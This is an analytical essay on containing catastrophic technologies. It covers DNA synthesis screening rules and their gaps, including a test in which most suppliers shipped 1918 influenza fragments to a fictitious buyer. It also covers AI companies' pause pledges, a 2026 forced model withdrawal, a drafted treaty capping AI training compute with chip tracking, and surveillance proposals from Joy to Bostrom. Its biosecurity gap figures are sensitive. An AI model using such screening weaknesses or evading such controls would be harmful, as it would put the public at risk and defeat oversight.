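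Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, covers every supplier and user in the country but is voluntary. By August 2026 ministers were considering a law (The Star, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, 2026). The European Commission's proposal is the strictest. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen, and member states would audit them (Mehta and Hopkins, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026).

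| Measure | Who has to act | Penalty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2026 | Researchers with federal life sciences money, and their suppliers | Loss of funding, for up to five years | Takes full effect in October 2027 |
| British guidance, 2024 | All suppliers and users | None for ignoring the guidance | Ministers are considering a law |
| EU proposal, 2025 | All businesses making or selling in the EU | Fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |

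### Who can still buy without a check

The new American policy does not cover the private laboratories that Trump's order was meant to reach. A supplier with both federal and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, and large American DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market. Responsible companies benefit from such a law because their competitors can no longer save money by not screening.

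American rules can affect foreign companies too, since Americans buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA and a supplier that wants those customers has to comply. Mehta and Hopkins think American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. China and India have no national screening policy, though China's largest suppliers belong to the consortium.

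Someone planning an attack needs only one careless seller. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. The consortium can still account for 80 percent of the market because a few large companies make most of the sales. Zakaria and colleagues also cite a test in which a fictitious organization with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza genome from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six sent them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested. The genome had been public since 2005, despite Kurzweil and Joy's objections, so the sellers were one of the remaining barriers to an attack.

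Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target for nine in ten suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. How much protection this would give depends on what happens after a refusal. If a refused buyer can try elsewhere, and each supplier has a 10 percent chance of missing the danger, the buyer has a 65 percent chance of success within ten attempts. If the first refusal leads to an arrest, the chance is 10 percent. The new American policy is therefore much stronger because it requires screeners to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, provided that someone there follows up.

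Benchtop synthesizers pose a separate problem because they make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. The 2026 policy requires a new machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is close to Merkle's "broadcast architecture", which can work for a machine that makes DNA, although it cannot control a living organism.

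The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines that laboratories already own, but does not oblige them to. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised the problem of these existing machines, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese article based on coverage in *Science*. NIST also has a great deal to do in less than a year, and the government has not given it enough extra money for the work.

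### Bostrom's few providers and the actual market

Governments have hardly begun to limit DNA synthesis to the few closely monitored providers that Bostrom proposes. The market has hundreds of suppliers, and anyone who can pay may be able to buy a synthesis machine.

But the policy of 2026 may create a chokepoint at the screening services instead, since many suppliers can send their orders to the same few screeners, nearly all of them American. If officials watch the screeners closely, it matters less how many companies make the DNA. A screener with many clients could also notice a customer who had spread a suspicious purchase among several suppliers, which no single supplier could detect. The Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse for this purpose in 2004. Under this arrangement, customers could still choose among suppliers, whereas Bostrom's plan would deliberately favour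 a few large companies, giving them great power over prices and over what biologists could make. Mehta and Hopkins worry that strict rules may also favour large companies.

Screening also puts Bostrom's "structured transparency" into practice. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT, compares orders with its list of dangerous sequences while both are encrypted. This protects the customer's trade secrets and prevents anyone from using the list as a guide to weapons. In 2001 the United States objected that the biological weapons protocol would put business secrets at risk. Encryption removes much of that objection for DNA orders, though it would not help with inspections inside a factory.

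### AI companies' promises to pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed its letter. No leading company stopped, although only a handful can build the most capable models, which might seem to make a voluntary pause easier to arrange than it was among biologists in 1974.

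Companies were more willing to promise to pause later if their own tests showed a danger. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. But each company would set its own limits, and nobody could penalize it for changing them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made such a promise in 2023 but dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The penalty was some damage to its reputation. That November the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

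Anthropic can still choose to pause, but nobody should rely on it to do so. Like Joliot in 1939, it had no assurance that others would hold back too. The flu researchers who paused in 2012 gave up only a year of one kind of experiment, whereas an AI company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its customers and its best staff, and the rivals may build the dangerous system anyway. This is also a problem for Bostrom's suggestion that the leading developer pause alone, since the leader has the most to lose.

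In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI models should undergo mandatory testing by third parties, according to The Star. Mandatory testing would disadvantage Anthropic much less than pausing alone, because its competitors would have to undergo it too. The DNA companies had wanted a law for the same reason.

### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

That month President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily give the American government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About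 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) covers these events. "De facto licensing" is a fair description, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days may not treat an official request as optional.

Export law was an unusual tool for this purpose. It normally keeps goods and knowledge from foreigners, whereas a licence would depend on whether a model is safe enough for anyone to use. Its advantage was speed, because the Commerce Department already had the power and could use it in days. The DNA policy took a year and a half to write and will take most of another year to come into full force. Bostrom had doubted that authorities could respond in time to a sudden danger, but in this case they did, because the model was controlled by a company they could contact directly.

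The two American policies are inconsistent. A laboratory that buys DNA can read the rules and the penalty for breaking them, but that penalty may never apply to a private buyer. An AI company faces a much heavier penalty under standards that outsiders cannot examine. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials who can withdraw a model without publishing a standard may do so for good reasons, but they could also use the power to punish a company they dislike, and it would be hard for outsiders to tell which had happened.

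The DNA rules provide for collecting information about people who order genes, and the AI framework for examining models before their release. Both are far less intrusive than the High-tech Panopticon because neither involves watching the general public. They are also national, so an American request for early access does not bind a foreign developer.

### A treaty to limit AI by counting chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement meant to bind foreign developers too. A coalition led by the United States and China would prevent the development of superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²².

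The parties would not trust each other, so inspectors would track AI chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard model for AI work, would have to keep it in a facility monitored by the coalition's technical body. Sixteen H100s cost several hundred thousand dollars, which many companies and universities can afford. But 16 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, so someone hiding a cluster of that size could not do much with it quickly.

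National governments would enforce the rules at home. If a country broke them or refused to join, members could impose trade restrictions, then turn to sabotage and, as a last resort, use force against its computing centres. Force would be a much stronger sanction than anything in the Biological Weapons Convention, and dangerous to use against a nuclear power. According to the proposal itself, the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

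The inspectors would monitor chips, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁴ in less than seven years and fall below the limit. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient or make the agreement harder to verify. To enforce this ban, governments would also have to know what certain scientists were working on, interview them and protect those who reported violations.

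Nearly all of this appears in Joy's 2000 essay, including the scientists who report their colleagues. Scher and colleagues specify much more precisely than Joy what inspectors would count. They can do so because advanced AI currently depends on large numbers of specialized chips, much as the atomic bomb depended on uranium.

### If the chokepoint disappears

Cheaper AI would weaken these controls in two ways. People with ordinary computers could become able to train advanced models, which the ban on research is supposed to delay. Copying is the more immediate danger, because running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. If a developer publishes a dangerous model, or a thief takes it, the government can order the company to withdraw its service but cannot recall the copies. A 30-day inspection is useful only if it takes place before the model is published or stolen.

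For DNA, the equivalent would be a machine that a hobbyist could build without any lock. Screening would then restrain only people willing to submit to it. Governments could try to control the ingredients, as Church suggested in 2004 when he called for licensing both the instruments and the chemicals they use. Growing a dangerous virus also takes practical skill that is hard to learn from a manual, though nobody knows how long that will remain an obstacle. Zakaria and colleagues compare screening to one of several slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If four independent checks each stopped half of all attempts, about 6 percent would get through. That would be a great improvement for most crimes, but it might still let through too many attempts to start a plague.

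If all these chokepoints failed and defences had not improved, governments would face the choice Bostrom described between watching people and accepting the danger. Gronvall supports screening but regards it as one measure among many. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help whether an epidemic came from nature or a laboratory.

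## Why the proposed remedies became more coercive

Joy did not confront the choice between monitoring people and accepting the danger, because he hoped to stop dangerous knowledge before anyone had it. Nineteen years later, Bostrom described what monitoring everyone would involve. Comparing Joy, Rees and Bostrom on the same seven questions shows a less straightforward pattern than remedies becoming more coercive as fears grew.

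### The three proposals side by side

| | Joy, 2000 | Rees, 2003–2022 | Bostrom, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who restrains? | States bound by treaty, inspectors, and scientists under oath | Scientists, national regulators and perhaps new international agencies | States able to watch everyone, and a global institution able to overrule states |
| Whom? | Researchers and companies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | Scientists and companies (he doubts that rules would reach a loner) | Everybody, and every state |
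| What? | Inquiry and development | Risky experiments and harmful uses | Preparing or using means of mass destruction, plus a few lines of research |
| Before or after discovery? | Before | Both | Mostly after, with a system built beforehand |
| By what sanction? | Exposure by inspectors and colleagues, with no penalty named | Reputation and ordinary law | Interception and arrest of individuals, compulsion of states |
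| Over what territory? | The world | The world, though he doubts that anyone could enforce the rules | The world, without exceptions |
| How firmly? | Recommends it, while still looking for better answers | Recommends modest measures and calls universal surveillance unpalatable | Gives a reason for it but no overall verdict |

Bostrom's column gives what he thinks general protection would require, which is far more than he suggests doing first.

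Between Joy and Bostrom, the people under restraint widen from researchers to everybody. The world has something like ten million researchers, or about one person in 800. Joy's inspectors would have had little business with the other 799, whereas the High-tech Panopticon would cover a retired bus driver as closely as a virologist. The thing restrained also changes, from inquiry to conduct, so the moment of intervention moves from before a discovery to after it. (Bostrom wants the cameras in place early, but the officers could not act on a danger until somebody knew about it.)

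Rees asks for less than Joy did in almost every row of the table, and goes further only in discussing universal surveillance, which he dislikes. Even among these three writers, then, the proposed remedies became less coercive after Joy's in 2000 before becoming more coercive with Bostrom's in 2019.

Whether the remedies became more coercive depends on whose freedom one counts. Researchers would lose the most freedom under Joy's plan. People outside research, such as bus drivers, would lose nothing under Joy's plan but would lose most of their privacy under Bostrom's. Governments would also lose more under Bostrom's, because Joy expected them to consent to treaties, while Bostrom describes an institution that could overrule them. Privacy and national sovereignty came to look expendable while freedom of inquiry recovered some of its protection, and this shift needs explaining.

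### Whether a structural diagnosis leads to coercion

The remedies may have become more coercive because the diagnosis became more general. Joy named three technologies, while Bostrom traces the "root cause" of the danger to "two structural properties of the contemporary world order", the weak policing of individuals and the weak coordination of states. If the danger comes from how the world is organized, banning a particular germ or machine would not remove it.

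This argument has some merit, because nobody can ban an invention that nobody has thought of. Suppose that ten dangerous inventions are on the way, each with an independent 20 percent chance of leading to devastation, and that people foresee seven of them and ban those perfectly. The other three still leave a 49 percent chance of devastation. A system that cut the chance to 2 percent for every invention, foreseen or not, would reduce the overall chance to 18 percent.

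However, surveillance is less general than this makes it sound. The software in a freedom tag has to distinguish suspicious hand movements from innocent ones. If only the attacker knows that glass, metal and a battery make a bomb, an officer watching the video will think the attacker is mending a lamp. Bostrom says that how feasible it is to stop such attacks depends partly on whether the police can observe the preparations and tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. Joy had faced much the same difficulty with his inspectors. The authorities still need a list of forbidden acts, although surveillance lets them draw it up later than a ban would.

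Bostrom's main example also counts against the explanation. "Easy nukes" is a single technology, known in full detail, and the scenario still ends with informers and police raids. Someone who believed that easy nukes were the only black ball in the urn would have just as much reason to want the raids.

Joy blamed a structural cause, competition under global capitalism, and wrote that people were entering the new century "with no plan, no control, no brakes". His remedy for this cause was moral. He wanted people to find outlets for their creative energy "beyond the culture of perpetual economic growth", and took from the French writer Jacques Attali the idea of a utopia founded on altruism. He proposed inspectors only for particular technologies. His structural argument led to his least coercive proposals, the reverse of what the explanation predicts.

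### Von Neumann's diagnosis and Russell's remedy

Two earlier writers make a better test, because each had only half of what the explanation says should go together.

The mathematician John von Neumann had contributed to the hydrogen bomb and was a member of the American Atomic Energy Commission when he wrote *Can we survive technology?* (1955) for the business magazine *Fortune*. In his view, industrial societies had long coped with the tensions of technical progress by spreading over more territory and forming larger political units. Faster machines and communications mostly led people to do things on a larger scale in the same time, rather than the same things more quickly. By the middle of the twentieth century, the scale was approaching that of the whole earth, and there was no more room to expand. He thought the resulting crisis was inherent in the relation of technology to geography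 and political organization, not the result of accidents or human errors.

His most striking example was control of the climate, which he expected within a few decades. People might spread a thin layer of coloured matter over an ice field to make it absorb more sunlight and melt. A measure taken in one temperate region could critically affect another a quarter of the way round the globe, so every nation's weather would concern all the others.

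Von Neumann's diagnosis was as structural as Bostrom's, but he did not advocate world control, though people sometimes count him among its early advocates. He called the suppression of particular technologies a "pseudosolution" for several reasons. The parts of science are so intertwined that, in the long run, suppressing any one of them would require ending all technical progress. Useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that officials can keep military science secret for perhaps five years. Whoever broke a ban would gain a military advantage, so somebody would have to enforce it worldwide, but an authority strong enough to do that could exist only if the world's international problems were already solved. He also doubted that an industrial civilization would accept such a ban unless the disasters it feared had already happened.

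The point about authority is a good objection to any plan in which states must agree to create a world government that would then make them agree. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's other possibility, a superpower so dominant that it can impose a solution, because that would not require states to agree first.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that people's fear of it would last. He expected new political forms to be necessary but did not describe them. In the meantime he could recommend only "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and the qualities of "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

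The philosopher Bertrand Russell, by contrast, proposed a drastic remedy for a single dangerous technology. In *The Atomic Bomb*, a newspaper article published nine days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Russell (1945) called for an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. It would control all the world's uranium, guard the ore with its own armed forces and take over every existing bomb and bomb factory. He thought such an authority would be irresistible and that wars would cease, apart from a few brief revolts.

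He feared this was Utopian, since neither the Americans nor the Russians would agree to it. His "less Utopian and less desirable" alternative was for the Americans, while they alone had the bomb, to insist that every country outside a close alliance with them disarm, and to fight one or two short wars if necessary. If they would not do this either, he hoped a single power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to keep the peace by itself. Bostrom's dominant superpower, described seventy-four years later, is much the same idea.

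Russell thought resolutions to outlaw the bomb were "futile", according to a report of a speech in The Spectator (1947). He thought that inspection of the kind the Americans had proposed in 1946 might stop countries making bombs in peacetime, but that inspectors could not stop a government from starting again once a war began. He saw no answer to this except a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons.

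Russell was also prepared to threaten war to get one. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) examines his recommendations between 1945 and 1948. In public, up to 1947, Russell held that the West should go to war with the Soviet Union unless it accepted international control, and that the Soviets would probably give way. In a private letter of May 1948 he still supported the threat but no longer thought they would yield without a war. He wanted to take away their right to arm themselves and make war, but not to abolish their form of government. Bostrom similarly limits his global institution to disputes that could devastate civilization.

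Russell was not alone. Albert Einstein proposed a world government in *The Atlantic* in 1947. *Einstein Writes* (Sullivan, 2008) reproduces a passage in which he refused to allow any member to secede and accepted that this might mean civil war.

A structural diagnosis therefore did not lead von Neumann to propose coercive remedies, and Russell came to propose extremely coercive ones without such a diagnosis. Two cases can't disprove a tendency, but they show that something other than the diagnosis must determine how much force a writer will consider.

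### Easy weapons and people who cannot be deterred

The case for watching everyone in "easy nukes" depends on three features of the scenario, and changing any one of them removes the need. If the bomb required plutonium, governments could guard the plutonium and leave everybody alone. If anyone could make the bomb but everyone feared prison, the threat of punishment would be enough. If some people did not fear prison but could make nothing deadlier than a kitchen knife, society would tolerate the risk. No country puts police cameras in home kitchens to prevent stabbings, although almost every home has knives and some people kill with them whatever the penalty.

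Guarding materials and threatening punishment both fail when all three features are present: the ingredients are everywhere, one use does enormous harm, and some people do not care what happens to them. If nobody has a defence, the only remaining option is to catch people while they are preparing. This conclusion holds whether or not the urn contains other black balls.

Joy's argument already had the first two of these features in 2000. He said much less about people whom punishment would not deter. He feared "extreme individuals", but pointed out that "you need not be suicidal" to release a destructive nanomachine, because its maker could design it to attack only a certain region or group.

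Attackers who cannot be deterred are more prominent in Rees than in Joy. Rees said in his 2006 lecture that terrorists like those of al-Qaeda would willingly set off a nuclear weapon in a city centre and die with their victims. Bostrom includes such people in the definition of his hypothesis. Of the possible causes of the move to more coercive remedies, the growing prominence of these attackers follows the order of the texts most closely.

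Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, explains much less about the control of states. Governments mostly care what happens to them, and the idea isn't needed to explain why they arm. Russell thought the Americans and the Russians would each insist on keeping the means to exterminate the other because neither trusted the other, and Bostrom's "safe first strike" depends on the same mistrust. The case for watching every individual is newer than the case for a world authority, which was complete in 1945.

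Bostrom's text also strongly supports the view that the demand for general protection made the remedies more coercive. He considers closer oversight of laboratories and their suppliers sufficient for partial protection against biological dangers. He proposes worldwide surveillance only when the aim is general protection against the same dangers.

Bostrom's demand for general protection leads to surveillance only because some unknown invention might, like the bomb of glass and metal, be made from common materials. If every possible black ball needed plutonium, guarding plutonium would be enough. The demand for generality explains why Bostrom would want the system ready before anyone has identified a danger, but not why the system has to watch people.

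### Losing hope of stopping discovery

Joy feared cheap weapons and extreme individuals but did not propose watching everybody, probably because he thought there was still time to prevent the discoveries. He left no plan for what to do once they were made. Bostrom's thought experiment begins with the discovery already made, so the two men were to some extent answering different questions.

Confidence that anyone could prevent discovery fell between 2000 and 2019, but the texts give little support to the natural explanation that scientists had tried to restrain themselves and failed. Bostrom puts his history of scientific self-censorship in a note, where he credits Szilard with "some partial successes". In the main text he argues instead that even perfect secrecy would not prevent somebody else from making the same discovery, which would hold even if every scientist asked to keep quiet had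 done so.

Rees did not think the record was bad either, and called the pause on gene splicing "an encouraging precedent", though perhaps an over-cautious one. The growing number of people who might make or publish a discovery seems to have discouraged both men more than any particular failure did.

Compulsion has also failed to stop the spread of knowledge. Bostrom mentions that American government agencies tried and failed to block the publication and use of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. He seems to have given up on controlling knowledge, whether through scientists or the state, and looked for something else to control. Bad experience with voluntary secrecy is less convincing as the main reason for turning to the state, because bad experience with official secrecy should then have turned people back.

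### The attacks of 2001 and the price of watching

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments expanded surveillance and many citizens accepted it. These events probably influenced people writing about catastrophe. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans that autumn directly affected laboratories. Bostrom notes that controls on access to dangerous germs have become more important since then, and that American institutions must now assess the suitability of employees who handle them. He sees two weaknesses in this system. A person rejected in one country can look for another with laxer rules, and the controls still focus on samples of germs when information is increasingly the problem.

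The attacks of 11 September don't explain the change in the proposals well, though. Joy was writing about mass killing by individuals seventeen months before them, and he became less coercive afterwards. Rees seems to have accepted surveillance more readily in 2003 than in 2006, perhaps because fear had faded, but this is a guess. Bostrom calls even these attacks "insignificantly small-scale" by the standards of his article, and his argument does not depend on them.

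The falling price of surveillance matters more. A week has 168 hours, so watching one person around the clock takes 4.2 officers working 40 hours each. Watching eight billion people would take about 34 billion officers. Even if each officer could follow ten people at once, the system would need about 3.4 billion, roughly everyone in the world who has a job. Nobody had to consider universal surveillance seriously until machines could do nearly all the watching.

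In 2019 Bostrom wrote that a state making full use of existing technology could plausibly deal with "a considerable chunk" of the dangers from individuals. He also quoted a description of the mobile phone as "a personal tracking device that can also be used to make calls". Rees does not say why he became more willing between 2006 and 2014 to believe that universal surveillance might work, but smartphones spread around the world in those years.

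Cheap cameras turn surveillance from a fantasy into a policy that somebody could adopt or reject, but they are not evidence that anyone needs watching. Russell's career supports this view of feasibility. His threat of war made sense to him only while the Americans alone had the bomb. Perkins points out that after the West learned of the Soviet test in September 1949, nobody could reasonably expect a short, easily won war. Russell still wanted a world government but had lost the means of forcing it on anyone. In 1958 he wrote a speech called *Only World Government Can Prevent the War Nobody Can Win* for a disarmament conference, which the Swiss government banned.

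### A call to action and a conditional analysis

Joy thought that the last chance to assert control was "rapidly approaching", and he wanted readers to act. He said he had already raised the subject at two events and had asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take it up with the Pugwash Conferences. So he had a reason to propose measures that people might accept. Bostrom describes his ambition as "more limited: to provide a framework for thinking" about such dangers. Because he is not asking anyone to support his conclusions, he can follow an assumption to one that almost everyone would hate.

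Much of the apparent increase in coercion comes from comparing Joy's recommendations with Bostrom's thought experiment. It is fairer to compare what each man recommended. Joy called for inspectors and limits on research in 2000, while Bostrom's practical advice in 2019 consisted of measures such as better air filters and closer supervision of laboratories. By that measure, Joy was more coercive.

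Readers made a similar mistake about Russell. In 1947 the journalist I. F. Stone sarcastically summed up his advice as "why not drop one more bomb on Russia", leaving out the offer that was supposed to come first. Perkins objects that an ultimatum that is expected to succeed is morally different from a plan for war. But Russell still recommended that governments issue the ultimatum, so he was responsible for what would follow if he had misjudged Stalin. Bostrom's "if" is a stronger defence, because he leaves open whether people should accept surveillance.

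Even so, the difference in purpose cannot fully explain why the remedies became more coercive. Bostrom could have written an equally detached analysis of treaties or vaccines, and it would not have ended with everyone wearing a camera. His conclusion also depends on his premises, even though the argument is hypothetical.

### Whether there is a trend at all

If three writers proposed remedies of different severity, and severity was unrelated to date, the remedies would still become steadily more severe over time in one case out of six. They would become either steadily more severe or steadily less severe in one case out of three. The remedies proposed by Joy, Rees and Bostrom do not become steadily more severe, because Rees's do not fit that pattern.

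The pattern holds less well when other writers are added, because with Russell included, the most violent proposal is the earliest. Not everyone welcomed his idea. Five American periodicals refused his 1946 article on the bomb and the prevention of war, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 121383*, an entry in a catalogue of his letters. But Sullivan says world government had some currency at the time, and the American government itself proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946.

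Several proposals since 2019 have been milder than the High-tech Panopticon. Buterin wants to speed up defensive technology, and Bostrom himself has suggested spreading ownership of AI companies among investors worldwide. Nielsen resembles von Neumann in this respect. He regards the danger as "a fundamental recurring challenge" that runs through genetic engineering, nanotechnology, climate change and AI. In the same essay, as quoted by Tanglao (2024) in *Michael Nielsen*, he proposes working on the kinds of safety that markets do not supply and on differential technological development. In his February 2026 essay *Which Future?*, he argued that people will never invent most possible technologies, so the world's vulnerability depends on the ideas and institutions that guide the search. Nottingham, a reader who published notes on the essay, found in it "a refreshing realism about the benefits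 of surveillance", so Nielsen has not ruled out the harsher remedy.

Proposals have also moved the other way. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would allow its members to bomb a data centre as a last resort, which is closer to Russell's position than to Joy's. It would not require anyone to wear a camera, because AI currently depends on chips that inspectors can count.

That contrast is good evidence that the choice of remedy depends mostly on the kind of danger. Where a danger depends on something scarce, even writers who fear extinction propose to control the scarce thing and the governments and companies that hold it. Surveillance of everyone comes up when the means are common, a single use is intolerable, and some possible users do not care about punishment. These conditions, together with the belief that nobody can prevent the discovery, are the main premises of Bostrom's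 argument. Because he also wants protection against inventions that nobody has foreseen, he treats surveillance as something to build in advance rather than only in an emergency, and cheap computing makes it affordable.

Much of the remaining difference between Joy and Bostrom arises because Joy wrote a plea and Bostrom wrote a philosophical analysis. The attacks of 2001 and the failures of scientific self-restraint probably made readers more willing to listen, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on them. Each man's private motives are harder to know, since people do not always publish their real reasons.
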